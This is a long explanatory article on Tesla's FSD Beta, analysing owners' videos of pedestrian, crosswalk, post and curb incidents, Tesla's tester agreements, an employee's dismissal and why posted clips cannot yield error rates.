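If the perception software misses a person, the screen shows nobody there and the car doesn't slow for them. If planning is at fault, the person appears on the screen and the car may slow a little, but then it goes anyway or passes too close. Fixing perception errors requires better training of the perception networks, while fixing planning errors requires changing how the software weighs a person's safety against making progress.

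A perception error is possible even when the car's screen shows the person, because the software may have estimated the person's speed or direction incorrectly, as it may have done with the tram in Denver.

Tesla worked on both problems in the months after the Seattle video. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla releases FSD Beta 10.4 with improved vulnerable road user detection* (2021) reproduces the release notes from that November. "Vulnerable road users" are people without a car body around them, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Tesla gave two figures for detecting them:

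- Precision, the share of the network's detections that are real, went up 35%.
- Recall, the share of real road users that the network detects, went up 20%.

Recall can't exceed 100%, so if it rose by 20%, it was at most about 83% before. Taken at face value, this means the older network missed at least one in six of the vulnerable road users in Tesla's test data. Those data may well have been full of hard cases, such as distant or half-hidden people, and the network may detect a person in one image after missing them in the last. Still, the figure makes a missed pedestrian a realistic explanation for what happened in Seattle.

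The same notes list a separate 1.1% improvement in judging whether a detected person is relevant to controlling the car, which Tesla got by feeding the navigation route into the network. This makes sense because a pedestrian crossing a side street matters to a car about to turn there but hardly to one going straight. The change would have been little help under the monorail, where the car left its route, and it might even have hurt, since the route ran straight past the side street.

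A month after the near miss with the cyclist, Tesla reported another gain, of 44.9%, in detecting vulnerable road users. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Beta 10.11 Release Notes Reveal Significant Improvements*, this dramatically reduced false positives, in which the software detects people who aren't there. That should reduce needless braking, but missing a real cyclist is a different problem, and Tesla did not explain in either set of notes what went wrong in Russell's car.

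### The crosswalk clip of May 2023

The third video is much clearer on this point. On May 14, 2023, Qazi posted a few-second clip of a Tesla on version 11.4.1 approaching a marked crosswalk. He said he had filmed it in San Francisco, according to Ars Technica's *Tesla’s “Full Self-Driving” sees pedestrian, chooses not to slow down* (2023), though InsideEVs thought the location was a California suburb.

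The conditions were easy. It was sunny, and the crosswalk had painted lines and a sign on each side of the road. InsideEVs' *Watch Tesla's FSD Beta 11.4.1. Ignore Pedestrian On Marked Crosswalk* gives the car's speed as 28 mph and says that a pedestrian had already started crossing from the left when the car was roughly 50 yards away. The car's screen showed the pedestrian. The car began to slow, but then carried on and passed in front of the pedestrian, who had almost reached the middle of the road. Jalopnik's *It's Not Amazing That A Tesla Using FSD Blew Through A Crosswalk* reports that the road had two lanes and that oncoming cars had stopped.

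None of these accounts mentions any action by the driver, though pressing the accelerator could also explain why the car kept going. Qazi presented the pass as the software's own decision and called it one of the most "bullish / exciting" things he had seen on this version.

Several facts point to planning. The screen showed a pedestrian, so the software had detected one. The car slowed briefly, which suggests that the pedestrian also affected its speed. Qazi said the car had judged that it would get through first, and it did, so the software can't have been badly wrong about the pedestrian's distance or walking speed.

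Tesla had also been changing this behavior. According to the notes for version 11.4, the software made better decisions about whether to "assert or yield" at crosswalks by comparing several possible futures for the car's actions and the pedestrian's response. The car would also slow in advance when it estimated a high risk that someone would cross its path. Version 11.4.1 added more "assertiveness" toward crossing pedestrians when the car could "easily and safely" cross first, according to notes published by the electric-car news site Electrek. "Functioned exactly as designed" was a poor description of the swerve at the cyclist, but it may be accurate here, in which case the critics object to the design itself.

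Many drivers who saw the pedestrian on the screen would relax and expect the car to stop, but the picture shows only that the software has detected someone.

### Did the car have to yield?

Qazi argued that the car passed safely, as a human driver would have, without "slamming on the brakes". He said earlier versions would have wrongly stopped inside the crosswalk. Mashable's *Self-driving Tesla doesn’t yield for pedestrian. Tesla fan cheers* (2023) agreed that blocking a crosswalk is unsafe, but objected that the car had ample time to stop before reaching it.

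The numbers support Mashable, because the car could have stopped at the crosswalk without braking hard. At 28 mph it covers 41 feet per second, so from 50 yards (150 feet) it reaches the crosswalk in about 3.7 seconds. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a steady deceleration of v²/2d, or 5.6 feet per second squared (0.17 g) in this case. If the car waited a full second before braking, it would need 0.24 g. Both are below the 0.3 g at which Tesla's Safety Score began to count braking as hard. The 50 yards is an estimate from a video, but the car could have been a good deal closer and still stopped below that threshold.

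Qazi also said that the car slowed a little in case it needed to brake. That is reasonable while the car is still some distance from the crosswalk, but not once it is too close to stop. Even braking hard at 0.8 g, a car traveling at 28 mph needs about 33 feet to stop. For roughly the last 0.8 seconds before the crosswalk, the car could not have stopped in time if the pedestrian had started to jog.

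The critics were a little too confident about the law. InsideEVs called the pass an obvious violation. California Vehicle Code's *Section 21950* (2023) does require drivers to yield to a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk, and to slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires. The state's standard jury instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2023), explains that yielding means letting the other person go first, which the Tesla plainly didn't do.

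But California courts have not treated every driver who passes in front of a pedestrian as failing to yield. The best legal support for Qazi is Shaw (1939), a California judge's opinion in *People v. McLachlan* on a law with nearly the same wording. Shaw wrote that a driver need not wait when the pedestrian is so far from the car's path that "no interference between them is reasonably to be expected". This is close to Tesla's "easily and safely".

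In *People v. Hahn* (1950), the same court applied that rule to a driver who had started up from a traffic light while a pedestrian was still about 20 feet from his lane. The judges wrote that a pedestrian is entitled to cross without any threat that would reasonably make them step back or hesitate, and that the "pedestrian's heart, as well as his body, should be free from attack." They found it a close case but upheld the conviction.

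By that test, the Tesla probably broke its duty to yield. The pedestrian had almost reached the middle of a two-lane road, and the car's lane began on the other side of the center line, so the gap was far smaller than 20 feet. In the car's favor, a car already moving at 28 mph clears a crosswalk in well under a second, while one pulling away from a light takes longer. But a car passing at that speed just ahead of someone walking toward its lane tends to make them hesitate. Commenting on the clip in the Pixel Envy blog post *It Is Not Amazing That a Tesla Using FSD Blew Through*, Nick Heer writes that he would have felt nearly hit in the pedestrian's place. The accounts don't record whether the pedestrian flinched or slowed down, which a court would want to know.

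Many human drivers do the same thing, as Mashable conceded, but each decides for only one car. Tesla was setting the acceptable gap for software that some 400,000 customers could use, and Mashable suggested that the public should have a say in that decision before the update goes out.

The acceptable gap also varies by state. Washington's *RCW 46.61.235 Crosswalks* requires drivers to stop, and remain stopped, for a pedestrian who is on their half of the road or within one lane of it. The same rule applies to the street a car is turning onto, so it covers the swerve under the monorail. On a two-lane road, a pedestrian anywhere in the opposite lane is within one lane of the driver's half, so the car in Qazi's clip would have had to stop if he had filmed it in Seattle.

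## Posts, pillars and curbs: Seattle and San Jose

Posts, pillars and curbs don't move, so the software only has to locate them and leave enough room. FSD Beta did not do this reliably, and by early 2022 owners had videos of damaged wheels and a scuffed bumper.

### The monorail pillars in July 2021

Around July 10, 2021, Tesla began sending out version 9, the first to drive on cameras alone, without radar. Within days an owner posted a video of a night drive through Seattle, past the monorail's concrete columns. According to Jalopnik's *Videos Showing Off Tesla's New FSD Beta 9 Are Out*, the car generally drove fairly well, but the columns never appeared on its screen. The driver wondered whether the lack of radar explained this and the car's failure to detect a roadside planter.

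Jalopnik warned that a driver who trusted the system and stopped paying attention could have ended up in a column, but it did not report that the car steered at one. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* went further and described cars in owners' videos as "blind to concrete pillars in the middle of the road". The car's screen can't show whether that description is right, because it draws only a limited set of things, such as cars, people and lane lines. The software might have detected a solid obstacle that the screen had no image for.

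Galileo Russell drove the same street in rush hour that week (CleanTechnica, 2021). He took over soon after the car turned in alongside the monorail, then wondered if he had acted too soon, because the car was handling a pedestrian properly. He had to take over again further on, and once more when the car started to turn the wrong way. CleanTechnica does not describe the car heading for a column in any of these cases. The July accounts support the claims that the pillars were missing from one car's screen and that another car's driver had to take over several times beside them, but not the claim that either car steered at them.

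Russell's passenger theorized that the car mistook the row of pillars for a line on the road. If so, the car would have kept clear of them while it stayed in its lane, and nobody would have noticed the error until it changed lanes.

The loss of radar is probably not the main explanation. Russell said version 8.2, which still had radar, had also struggled under the monorail, and he thought version 9 was clearly better. He also admitted he wasn't sure how a human should drive that route.

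### The green post in San Jose

On February 4, 2022, John Bernal posted a nine-minute video of his Model 3 running version 10.10 (build 2021.44.30.15) in downtown San Jose. Bloomberg's *Tesla Fired Worker Who Posted YouTube Video of FSD Accident* gives the fullest account of the drive.

The drive started well. About two minutes in, the car slowed to let another car go by and moved from the far-right lane to a left-turn lane in time for the light, and Bernal praised it. It then had trouble finding the correct lane to turn into. At about 2:40 it turned right at a red light without stopping, although California requires a full stop first. His passenger pointed out that Tesla had just disabled a setting that let cars roll slowly through intersections. Tesla made that change to almost 54,000 cars after talks with NHTSA. The change dealt with stop signs, and EVXL's *FSD is not ready* noted that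 the software could apparently still roll through a right turn on red.

Less than a minute later the car made another right turn, too sharply, and hit a green post separating the road from a bike lane. Bernal grabbed the wheel and steered away, but too late. "I can't believe the car didn't stop," he said, according to road.cc.

Later in the drive, the car twice headed down railroad tracks, and Bernal took over both times. Electrek wrote that it drove into a tram lane, road.cc wrote that it tried to turn into one, and EVXL wrote both. After the seven-minute mark, it waited for pedestrians to cross and then veered toward two more sets of posts. It had done the same thing in San Jose eleven months earlier, on version 8.2.

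All the accounts place the collision in downtown San Jose, but they disagree about the damage:

| Account | Damage |
|---|---|
| Bernal, on WBUR | None to the car or to city property |
| Bloomberg | A scuffed front bumper |
| road.cc | A few scratches and scuff marks, which Bernal showed on camera |
| EVXL | A few scratches, and a slightly bent post |

Green paint from the post also came off on the bumper, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla FSD Beta Caught Hitting Something On Camera For The First Time*. CNBC wrote more dramatically that the car "knocked over bollards", in a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Fires Employee For Posting Video Showing Limits Of 'FSD' Beta Software*. The detailed accounts of the impact mention a single post, so the plural may come from the car's later swerve toward more of them. The evidence best supports a scuffed bumper and one slightly bent post. Bernal may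 not have counted as damage any marks that could be polished out.

Three days later Bernal posted a frame-by-frame analysis and called this the first "irrefutable" FSD Beta collision caught on camera, according to Techdirt's *Tesla Fires Employee For Posting Critical Footage To YouTube*. Tesla dismissed him that same month. Musk had agreed on Twitter in January that the program had not had a single crash. But Bernal's video was the first only if hitting a curb doesn't count as a collision. Kane (2021) reported in *Tesla Full Self Driving Beta Gone Wrong* that in December 2021 an owner named David Giglio posted video of his car, running version 10.8, hitting a curb with both driver's-side wheels. Giglio said both wheels were severely damaged and that Tesla would not pay.

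The San Jose collision did little harm because the post was flexible, the car was slow and nobody was in the bike lane. Streetsblog USA's *Tesla Autopilot Proves Plastic is Never Enough* (2022) argued that a plastic post can only remind drivers to keep out, and that cities should protect cyclists with concrete. That is a fair point about any car, whoever is driving. A concrete post would have kept the Tesla out of the bike lane, but the same steering error would have done much more damage to Bernal's car than a scuff.

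### How long the driver had

Bernal was watching the road with his hands near the wheel but not on it, although Tesla's warning told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. Notebookcheck's *YouTuber catches the first self-driving Tesla car accident evidence on video* wrongly said that he had met Tesla's requirements. It also said he was not at fault. Electrek said he was paying attention but trusted the car too much.

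A rough calculation shows how little time he was likely to have. Suppose a post stands a distance d to the side of the car's path, and the car starts curving toward it with a steady sideways acceleration a. After a time t the car has moved sideways by ½at², so it reaches the post after

t = √(2d/a)

With the post 1 meter away and a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², which is about 0.2 g and normal for a city turn, that comes to one second. Other values give similar answers:

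| Distance to the post | Gentle, 1 m/s² | Normal, 2 m/s² | Sharp, 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.0 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |
| 1 m | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 0.8 s |
| 2 m | 2.0 s | 1.4 s | 1.2 s |

The driver can't use the whole second, because the car is already moving sideways when the driver steers back and keeps moving that way while the correction slows it. If the driver steers away as hard as the car steered in, the correction has to begin within √(d/a), or about 0.7 seconds. The car moves only 9 centimeters off its line in the first 0.3 seconds, so the driver has almost nothing to notice until then. That leaves roughly 0.4 seconds to recognize the mistake and turn the wheel. Braking helps at low speed, but the driver still has to notice the problem first.

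Bernal's position was harder in one respect, because the car was supposed to be turning right and its only error was turning a little too tightly. To prevent the collision reliably, he would have needed to hold the wheel and correct turns that looked tight, including many that would have been fine.

Stumpf (2024) points out in *'Full Self-Driving' Teslas Keep Slamming Into Curbs* that a driver taking over may also have to turn the wheel quite hard before the system disengages. In another clip, a driver on FSD Beta pulls at the wheel repeatedly near a parked truck and says "I'm trying". Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University, one of the experts who reviewed the footage for the Washington Post, described "a short fight for control between the driver and the car", according to Al-Sibai in *Experts Alarmed by Videos of Tesla Full Self-Driving Totally Screwing Up*. The driver is very likely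 Bernal again, because WBUR played a recording of him saying nearly the same words beside a UPS truck.

Less attentive drivers need far longer to take over. Raffi Krikorian, who once led Uber's self-driving work, wrote in the Atlantic in 2026 about a crash in which his Model X hit a wall in San Francisco after the software steered and braked in a way he did not expect. Particle.news' *Ex-Uber Self-Driving Leader Says Tesla FSD Crash Exposes Risk of Near-Autonomy* summarizes the essay and mentions research in which drivers took up to eight seconds to fully resume control. Eight seconds is the extreme case and does not describe someone filming a stress test, but even a small fraction of that would be too slow to avoid a post 1 meter away.

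### Did the software miss the post?

Several outlets assumed that the software had failed to detect the post. InsideEVs' *Watch Tesla Model 3 Hit Pole* wrote that the car "seemingly" did not recognize it. The OECD's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta Causes Recorded Collision in San Jose*, an AI-generated database entry, gives failure to detect obstacles as the cause, without that qualifier. Notebookcheck was more careful, noting that the post stood in the shade and leaving open whether the software had missed it or had detected it and not reacted. Bernal's own description, that the car "overcorrected" into the post, sounds more like a steering or planning error. The press accounts don't mention whether the post appeared on the car's screen, which would have helped show whether the software detected it.

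A camera-only car might misplace a post because a camera records an object's direction but not its distance. Engineers can recover the distance by comparing views from two cameras set well apart, or by training a network on huge numbers of images to estimate depth from cues such as perspective and shading. Kilian Weinberger, who works on computer vision for autonomous vehicles at Cornell, told IEEE Spectrum that Tesla probably relied on training because its front cameras sit too close together for the two-camera method. Leaf Jiang, who has a commercial interest because his company sells two-camera systems, said that learned depth can fail in ambiguous scenes, such as when the software must tell an adult at 50 meters from a child at 25.

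The following is inference from how cameras work, and nobody outside Tesla has shown that it explains a particular collision.

A plastic post perhaps 8 centimeters wide covers less than a quarter of a degree at 20 meters, or about half the width of the full moon. Jiang's problem also applies to posts, because they come in different heights and a short one nearby can look like a tall one farther off. Curbs are low and often the same gray as the road and the sidewalk. At close range the hood can hide a curb from the front cameras, so the software has to remember where the curb was. Precision matters more here than in most city driving. A distance error of 3% at 10 meters is 30 centimeters, which hardly matters for following a truck but is enough to put a wheel into a curb.

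The monorail pillars are massive, but they are difficult for the software because it has few examples to learn from. Few streets have a row of concrete columns between the lanes. Weinberger thought more data helps with rare situations only up to a point, because "unique cases you can't train for".

Lidar would help with the distances, since it measures them directly. A map accurate to centimeters would also help, because it would already include the pillars of Seattle's monorail, which has stood since 1962. Marc Pollefeys, who has worked on camera-based self-driving at ETH Zurich, explained that a car with such a map can concentrate on whatever doesn't match it. A map is less useful for plastic posts, which drivers knock down and cities move. Mapping every street that customers might use is also expensive, whereas cameras are cheap enough to put in every car.

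Better sensing would not prevent every collision with a post. In a video from Austin in August 2026, a Tesla Robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat turned into a triangular space that flexible posts close off from traffic. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026) reports that the car stopped, crept forward, backed up, crept forward again, waited, and then pushed through the posts. The car had almost certainly detected them, because it stopped. Electrek blamed the car's decision-making and the lack of a detailed map, because the posts had been there since at least February 2024.

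That explanation is plausible, but the video doesn't rule out a remote operator. A person who knew the posts were plastic might well have decided to drive over them. Electrek also claimed that the car can't tell plastic from concrete, but one slow push through plastic posts doesn't establish that. Still, the Austin video is a good reason not to assume that a car that hits a post failed to see it.

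### Why the rear wheels hit the curb

Right turns near curbs involve an extra difficulty that every learner driver discovers. The rear wheels cut inside the path of the front ones.

In a slow, steady turn, an ordinary car rotates around a point in line with its rear axle. The lines from that point to the rear wheel and to the front wheel on the same side form a right triangle with the side of the car. The wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, is one of the short sides, and the front wheel's turning radius is the long one. By Pythagoras,

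rear radius = √(front radius² − wheelbase²)

A Model 3 or Model Y has a wheelbase of about 2.9 meters. When the front wheel follows a curve with a radius of 7 meters, the rear wheel follows one with a radius of √(7² − 2.9²), or about 6.4 meters. This puts the rear wheel 0.6 meters, or 2 feet, closer to the inside of the turn. If the front wheel clears the curb by 40 centimeters, the rear wheel goes 20 centimeters over it. In a turn with a 15-meter radius, the difference shrinks to about 0.3 meters.

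A gouge on only the inside rear wheel suggests that the front wheel cleared the curb and the car turned too tightly or too early. Giglio's car also hit the curb with its front wheel, so the rear wheel's tighter path alone can't explain the damage. It also can't explain the collision with the post in San Jose, which marked the front bumper.

Some cars reach a curb because they are already in the wrong place. In September 2021, according to Vice, Russell's car mistook a bus-stop cutout about 100 feet long for a lane, an error similar to the parking-lane mistake in San Jose. When the cutout ended, the car tried to drive over the curb, and Russell grabbed the wheel.

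### Curb strikes in versions 12 to 14

Complaints about curbs multiplied in spring 2024. Tesla had just released version 12, with its end-to-end network for city streets, and given owners of compatible cars in the US a free month of the software. Stumpf collected posts from owners whose cars had clipped curbs in turns. One said that a new wheel cost $870 and that Tesla would not replace the damaged one despite a video of the car hitting the curb. Another owner, quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Owners Complain 'Full-Self Driving' Keeps Driving Their Cars Into Curbs*, had a bill of nearly $3,000.

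Jalopnik couldn't tell whether the problem was new or whether more people were trying the software and posting about it. The free trial would have produced more complaints even if the cars hit curbs no more often per mile. But a few owners could compare versions in their own cars. In *NHTSA Complaint #11583129*, an owner in Washington State wrote that the car had driven very close to curbs on version 12.3.3, which earlier versions had not done, and then hit one on the first drive with 12.3.4. The owner with the $3,000 bill had also never had the problem before a recent update.

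These comparisons make a real change in version 12 fairly likely, but they can't show how large it was. The end-to-end design may be the reason. The network has no written rule to keep all four wheels a set distance from the curb, so it has to learn from examples how wide to turn, and it may learn to cut corners slightly.

When the software reached the Cybertruck in September 2024, as version 12.5, owners of the truck complained about curbs too. Lev Shamay wrote that his turned right too tightly and sometimes hit the curb with its rear wheels, Aregay reported in Torque News. Other owners described the same problem on left turns. Aregay suspected the truck's rear-wheel steering and thought that rear wheels are normally safe because they follow the front ones, which the geometry above contradicts. Rear-wheel steering should help, because at low speed it turns the rear wheels the opposite way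 from the front ones, which makes them cut in less. Without it, the truck's 3.6-meter wheelbase would make the rear wheels cut in by a meter on a curve with a 7-meter radius.

The best-known case on version 13 was a more serious crash. Jonathan Challinger wrote in February 2025 that his Cybertruck had failed to leave a lane that was ending and had hit a curb and then a light post in Reno, Nevada. Police confirmed a crash, but Fortune (2025) found that Challinger had already mentioned a serious accident in early January, which raised doubts about the date and therefore about which build the truck could have been running. If his account is right, the trouble began with lane choice, as it did at the bus stop in Seattle.

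Evidence on version 14 is thinner. The owner of a 2026 Model Y complained to NHTSA that on February 15, 2026, version 14.2.2.4 "failed to detect a stationary curb" and the car gouged its passenger-side rear tire. The complaint, copied in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11719682* (2026), is unverified, though the owner claims to have saved dashcam video. If the car was turning right, the front wheel had probably cleared the curb, and the software may have detected the curb but still turned too tightly.

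## What owners' videos can prove

The errors in Oakland, San Jose, Seattle and San Francisco became public because the people in the cars posted videos of them. For more than a year, outsiders who wanted to know how the car drove mostly had to rely on YouTube. Tesla released no data on FSD Beta's performance in 2021, as Vice pointed out, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, had trouble getting the software. The agency owned a Tesla with the option and tried to earn a good Safety Score like any other owner, but failed. On January 27, 2022, it emailed Tesla to ask for the beta, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta After Old Request Surfaces*.

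### How a drive became news

The first videos appeared within days of the October 2020 release. Schrader (2020), in *Tesla Owner Videos Show ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Has a Long Way*, described cars swerving in traffic and stopping in the middle of a turn. Two days later InsideEVs wrote about a 360-degree video by an owner called Tesla Raj, whose car changed lanes too late and then turned from the wrong lane.

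After that, most footage spread in a similar way. A tester with a channel filmed a long drive, someone cut out the worst few seconds, and news sites wrote about the clip. AI Addict's Oakland video went from YouTube to Road & Track and then, in March 2021, to a mailing list for educators, where Touretzky posted it as a warning about technology that puts lives at risk. The OECD's incident database later included an AI-generated entry, based on press coverage, about John Bernal's collision with a post. The entry stated a cause that nobody had established.

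As a video is retold, details get lost, such as the rest of the drive, the software version, or a reporter's qualifier like "seemingly". One collision can also lead to a dozen articles, so the number of articles mostly measures press interest.

News reports also mixed different kinds of problems. ABC17 News' *Tesla owners warned of ‘full self-driving’ risks even before fatal crash* lists problems seen in posted videos, including a car that nearly hit a parking garage wall and a driver who could set a top speed of 90 mph on a 35 mph street. Nearly hitting the wall was a driving error, but the driver chose the speed and the software allowed it.

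Good drives also made news. In *Watch Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta Work Wonders*, Loveday (2021) covered a night drive through heavy traffic the same way other outlets covered near misses.

### Tesla's terms for early testers

In September 2021 Vice's technology site, Motherboard, reported that everyone in Tesla's Early Access Program had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement barred testers from speaking to the media or giving journalists test rides. It allowed them to post videos but encouraged them to do so "responsibly and selectively" and to consider sharing fewer. It also warned that many people wanted Tesla to fail.

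Tesla chose the outside testers itself, and no one could apply. Vice found that they tended to be investors, fan-club presidents and other devoted owners. Many earned rewards when people bought a Tesla through their links, and their channels depended on software that Tesla could take away. Of the eight testers Vice approached, three declined to speak on the record, four did not reply, and one agreed to talk anonymously on the condition that Vice not ask what the software could do. Most of those who declined feared losing access to the beta more than being sued.

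Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* argued that the nondisclosure agreement had hardly mattered, because videos of the car driving badly were easy to find. Their availability shows that the agreement didn't stop such videos, but nobody can count the ones that testers decided not to post.

Soon after Vice's report, Musk said at a conference that he wasn't sure why the agreement existed. On October 11 he joked on Twitter that the agreement would be "available in perforated rolls" and seemed to confirm that version 10.2 had dropped it.

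NHTSA wrote to Tesla the next day anyway. The agency relies on drivers' reports to find defects, and its letter called any agreement that might discourage testers from reporting safety concerns "unacceptable". NHTSA added that even limits on public posts made it harder to get safety information. It attached a Special Order, a legal demand for information, with four requests:

1. Explain how testers accepted the agreements, and whether employees did so differently.
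2. Provide any agreement with testers who did not work for Tesla.
3. Provide any agreement with employees.
4. State whether owners had to accept similar terms to use ordinary Autopilot, and provide those terms.

Tesla had until November 1 to answer under oath or face fines of up to $22,992 a day and about $115 million in total. NHTSA issued the order as part of an existing Autopilot investigation, which also covered how Tesla kept drivers engaged, according to Claims Journal (2021). The request about employees mattered because employees made up about nine in ten of the program's drivers in March 2021, and an employee who posts video of a bad drive risks losing more than access to the beta.

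### Who took down the Seattle clip

Taylor Ogan, a hedge fund owner who says he has a Tesla with FSD, took a clip of the swerve under the monorail from Galileo Russell's video and posted it on Twitter, where it went viral. According to a screenshot Ogan shared, Russell told him to delete the clip, called the copying illegal, and said he would contact Twitter and Ogan's employer. Twitter removed the clip. Ogan said his use of it was fair use and that he had linked to the full video.

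HotHardware instead reported that Tesla was sending the takedown requests. Vice's account is more convincing because it is based on Russell's own message. It also fits US copyright law, which requires a takedown notice to come from the copyright owner or someone acting for them. The owner of a home video is normally the person who filmed it.

The takedown did little to hide the swerve, since other people had already shared it. The greater loss was Russell's original video, which he deleted. It covered all five of his drives along the monorail, because he wanted viewers to see "not only the good stuff". Five drives is a tiny sample, so if the swerve was the only serious error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 200 drives to 7 in 10. But viewers of the full video could at least compare the swerve with the other drives, which they can't do with a clip. In his next video,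 Russell said that Tesla didn't want testers sharing every clip, and that he would be "more selective with what I post".

Other people began saving copies of owners' videos. Carscoops reported that a Twitter user reposted part of a crash video in December 2021 in case the original disappeared. This kept footage of the crash available, but a partial copy leaves out some of what happened around it.

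### Why Tesla dismissed John Bernal

Bernal joined Tesla in August 2020 to label data and later became a test operator for driver-assistance systems, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Fires Employee Behind ‘AI Addict’ YouTube Channel and FSD Videos* (2022). He started the YouTube channel AI Addict in early 2021 because he considered FSD Beta a "potentially life-saving technology". Carscoops, citing records obtained by CNBC, reported that Tesla fired him in the second week of February 2022, days after he posted his collision video.

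According to Bernal, managers gave him two reasons in conversation: he had violated company policy, and running AI Addict conflicted with his job. His written dismissal notice gave no reason, according to The Weekend Leader's *Tesla fires worker who reviewed its full self-driving feature on YouTube* (2022). The Drive's *Tesla Fires Autopilot Employee Who Posted FSD Beta Collision to YouTube* reports that Bernal says he broke no policy by sharing the video. InsideEVs reported that he also told CNBC about a video call concerning "negative or critical content" about the beta, after which Tesla put nothing in writing.

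Bernal had a conflict of interest because Tesla paid him to test driver assistance while he ran a channel that reviewed it, and his viewers didn't necessarily know. Electrek (2022), which had often shared his videos, learned only after Tesla fired him that he had worked there.

But Bernal had the same conflict in March 2021, when his Oakland drive was in the news. By February 2022, however, he had filmed a collision, weeks after Musk agreed that the program had not had a single crash. More than 250,000 people watched the video. Judging by the timing, it is the most likely reason for his dismissal, though the evidence about what managers said comes from Bernal himself.

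Tesla also removed the beta from Bernal's car, although he had no strikes under its safety rules. CNBC reported that he had received the FSD package free as an employee, but he says he paid for it. If he did pay, the removal looks more like a punishment than the routine loss of a job perk.

### Researchers and experts who studied the videos

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at the universities of Copenhagen and Stockholm, used public videos because companies released so little data. For an earlier study he collected 93 videos, most showing Tesla's Autopilot and only nine showing Google's cars, according to Vice.

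In 2023 Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen published *The Halting Problem*, which won a best paper award at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. They closely examined individual encounters in 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, rather than surveying the whole set. The main problem was yielding, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). The cars had trouble recognizing when to stop and when someone else was stopping for them.

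In one encounter, a family of four stood at a curb with no crosswalk. The car slowed, and the parents waved it on, but it stopped beside them and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family started to cross, the car moved too, and they jumped back onto the sidewalk. A passenger rolled down the window and shouted an apology.

Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, explains that the software treats every human shape as a pedestrian and misses differences that people rely on, such as whether someone is running for a bus. In his recordings, the cars most often responded to unusual situations by stopping. Sometimes the cause was trivial, such as a traffic cone slightly out of place or another driver slow to enter a four-way stop.

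It is unclear how much of this applies to FSD Beta. The university's summary mentions Waymo, Cruise and Tesla but doesn't give each company's share of the footage. It describes the car in the family's encounter as driverless, with a passenger in the back seat, which suggests a robotaxi. In a supervised Tesla, the driver can end a halt by pressing the accelerator. In the crosswalk clip of May 2023, a Tesla did nearly the opposite of halting and went first. The study is good evidence that yielding is hard to automate, but weak evidence that Teslas halted too often.

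In *The Moment That The Driver Takes Over*, Song and Shangguan (2024) studied why drivers stepped in when they did. They collected 12 hours of video, 50 clips from 24 YouTubers, and transcribed speech and movement moment by moment. They describe four typical reasons: the car got too close to the one in front, drove at the wrong speed for the place, misread the lanes, or failed to yield to a pedestrian. In one clip, the driver watched the car turn into the oncoming lane. In another, the driver pressed the accelerator because the car was crawling through a construction zone.

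In a review published on February 10, 2022, The Washington Post showed six owners' videos to a panel of experts in self-driving research, development and safety analysis. The newspaper also checked each video with the owner who filmed it, according to Notebookcheck, which is more than most coverage did.

Al-Sibai recounts that the experts concluded the software might be too dangerous for public roads. In one video, a Tesla did not slow enough for a pedestrian crossing light-rail tracks. The experts thought the software had difficulty recognizing walk signals and did not seem to account for the possibility that people may step off a sidewalk into the road. Andrew Maynard thought the driver's struggle for the wheel beside a truck mattered because it raised doubts about whether a human could keep the car safe. An owner identified as Chris, from Fenton, Michigan, had used the software for about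 a year and thought it needed another decade. Other owners defended the beta and said their testing and sharing helped improve it.

An expert can tell from a clip that a maneuver was dangerous or that the driver struggled to take over. But judging whether the software is too dangerous for public roads also requires knowing how often these events happen, which six videos of malfunctions can't show.

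*Tesla Full Self-Driving Safety Analysis* (2022), published by the Dawn Project, a group critical of Tesla, tried to judge whether the software was safe enough and how quickly it was improving. It used 21 customer videos of versions 8 and 10, with just over seven hours of driving in total. But a comparison between versions is fair only if the videos show similar roads and owners chose which drives to post in the same way both times.

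### Why clips can't give an error rate

Suppose 10,000 drivers each cover 100 miles a week, and the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. Together they drive a million miles a week, so they could post 100 alarming clips every week. Someone watching those clips would think the car failed constantly, even though the average driver would go almost two years between errors.

The number of clips depends on four things:

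Clips per week = drivers × miles per driver × errors per mile × share of errors posted

Nobody outside Tesla knew the mileage well, and nobody at all knows the share of errors that owners post. With a million miles a week, very different software could produce the same number of clips:

| Error rate | Errors per week | Share posted | Clips per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 miles | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
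| One per 1,000 miles | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| One per 10,000 miles | 100 | 100% | 100 |

Trends in the number of clips are also hard to interpret. The program grew about 200-fold between the third quarter of 2021 and the end of 2022. If each car's mileage and owners' posting habits had stayed the same, ten times as many clips of errors would have meant a 20-fold fall in the error rate. But posting habits probably changed, because many early testers had video channels and most later buyers did not.

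Videos of clean drives have the same weakness. Rafael Santoni, a tester with a YouTube channel, said he left at least 90% of his testing unpublished because publishing it all would be too much work. That reason is innocent, but choosing which drives to publish can still distort the result. If errors occur at random, once every 10 miles on average, a 10-mile drive has a 37% chance (1/e) of having no errors. A tester who makes ten such drives has a 99% chance of getting at least one clean drive to post.

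Even without such selection, a clean drive proves little. As a rule of thumb, we can say with 95% confidence only that software that drives n miles without an error has an error rate below about 3 per n miles. Twenty clean miles are therefore compatible with an average of one error every 7 miles.

Some testers also attempt what Song and Shangguan call the "zero takeovers" challenge, in which they try to finish a drive without touching the controls. Success makes an attractive video, but trying for it gives the driver a reason to wait when the car does something odd, so a mistake can go further than it would with a more cautious driver.

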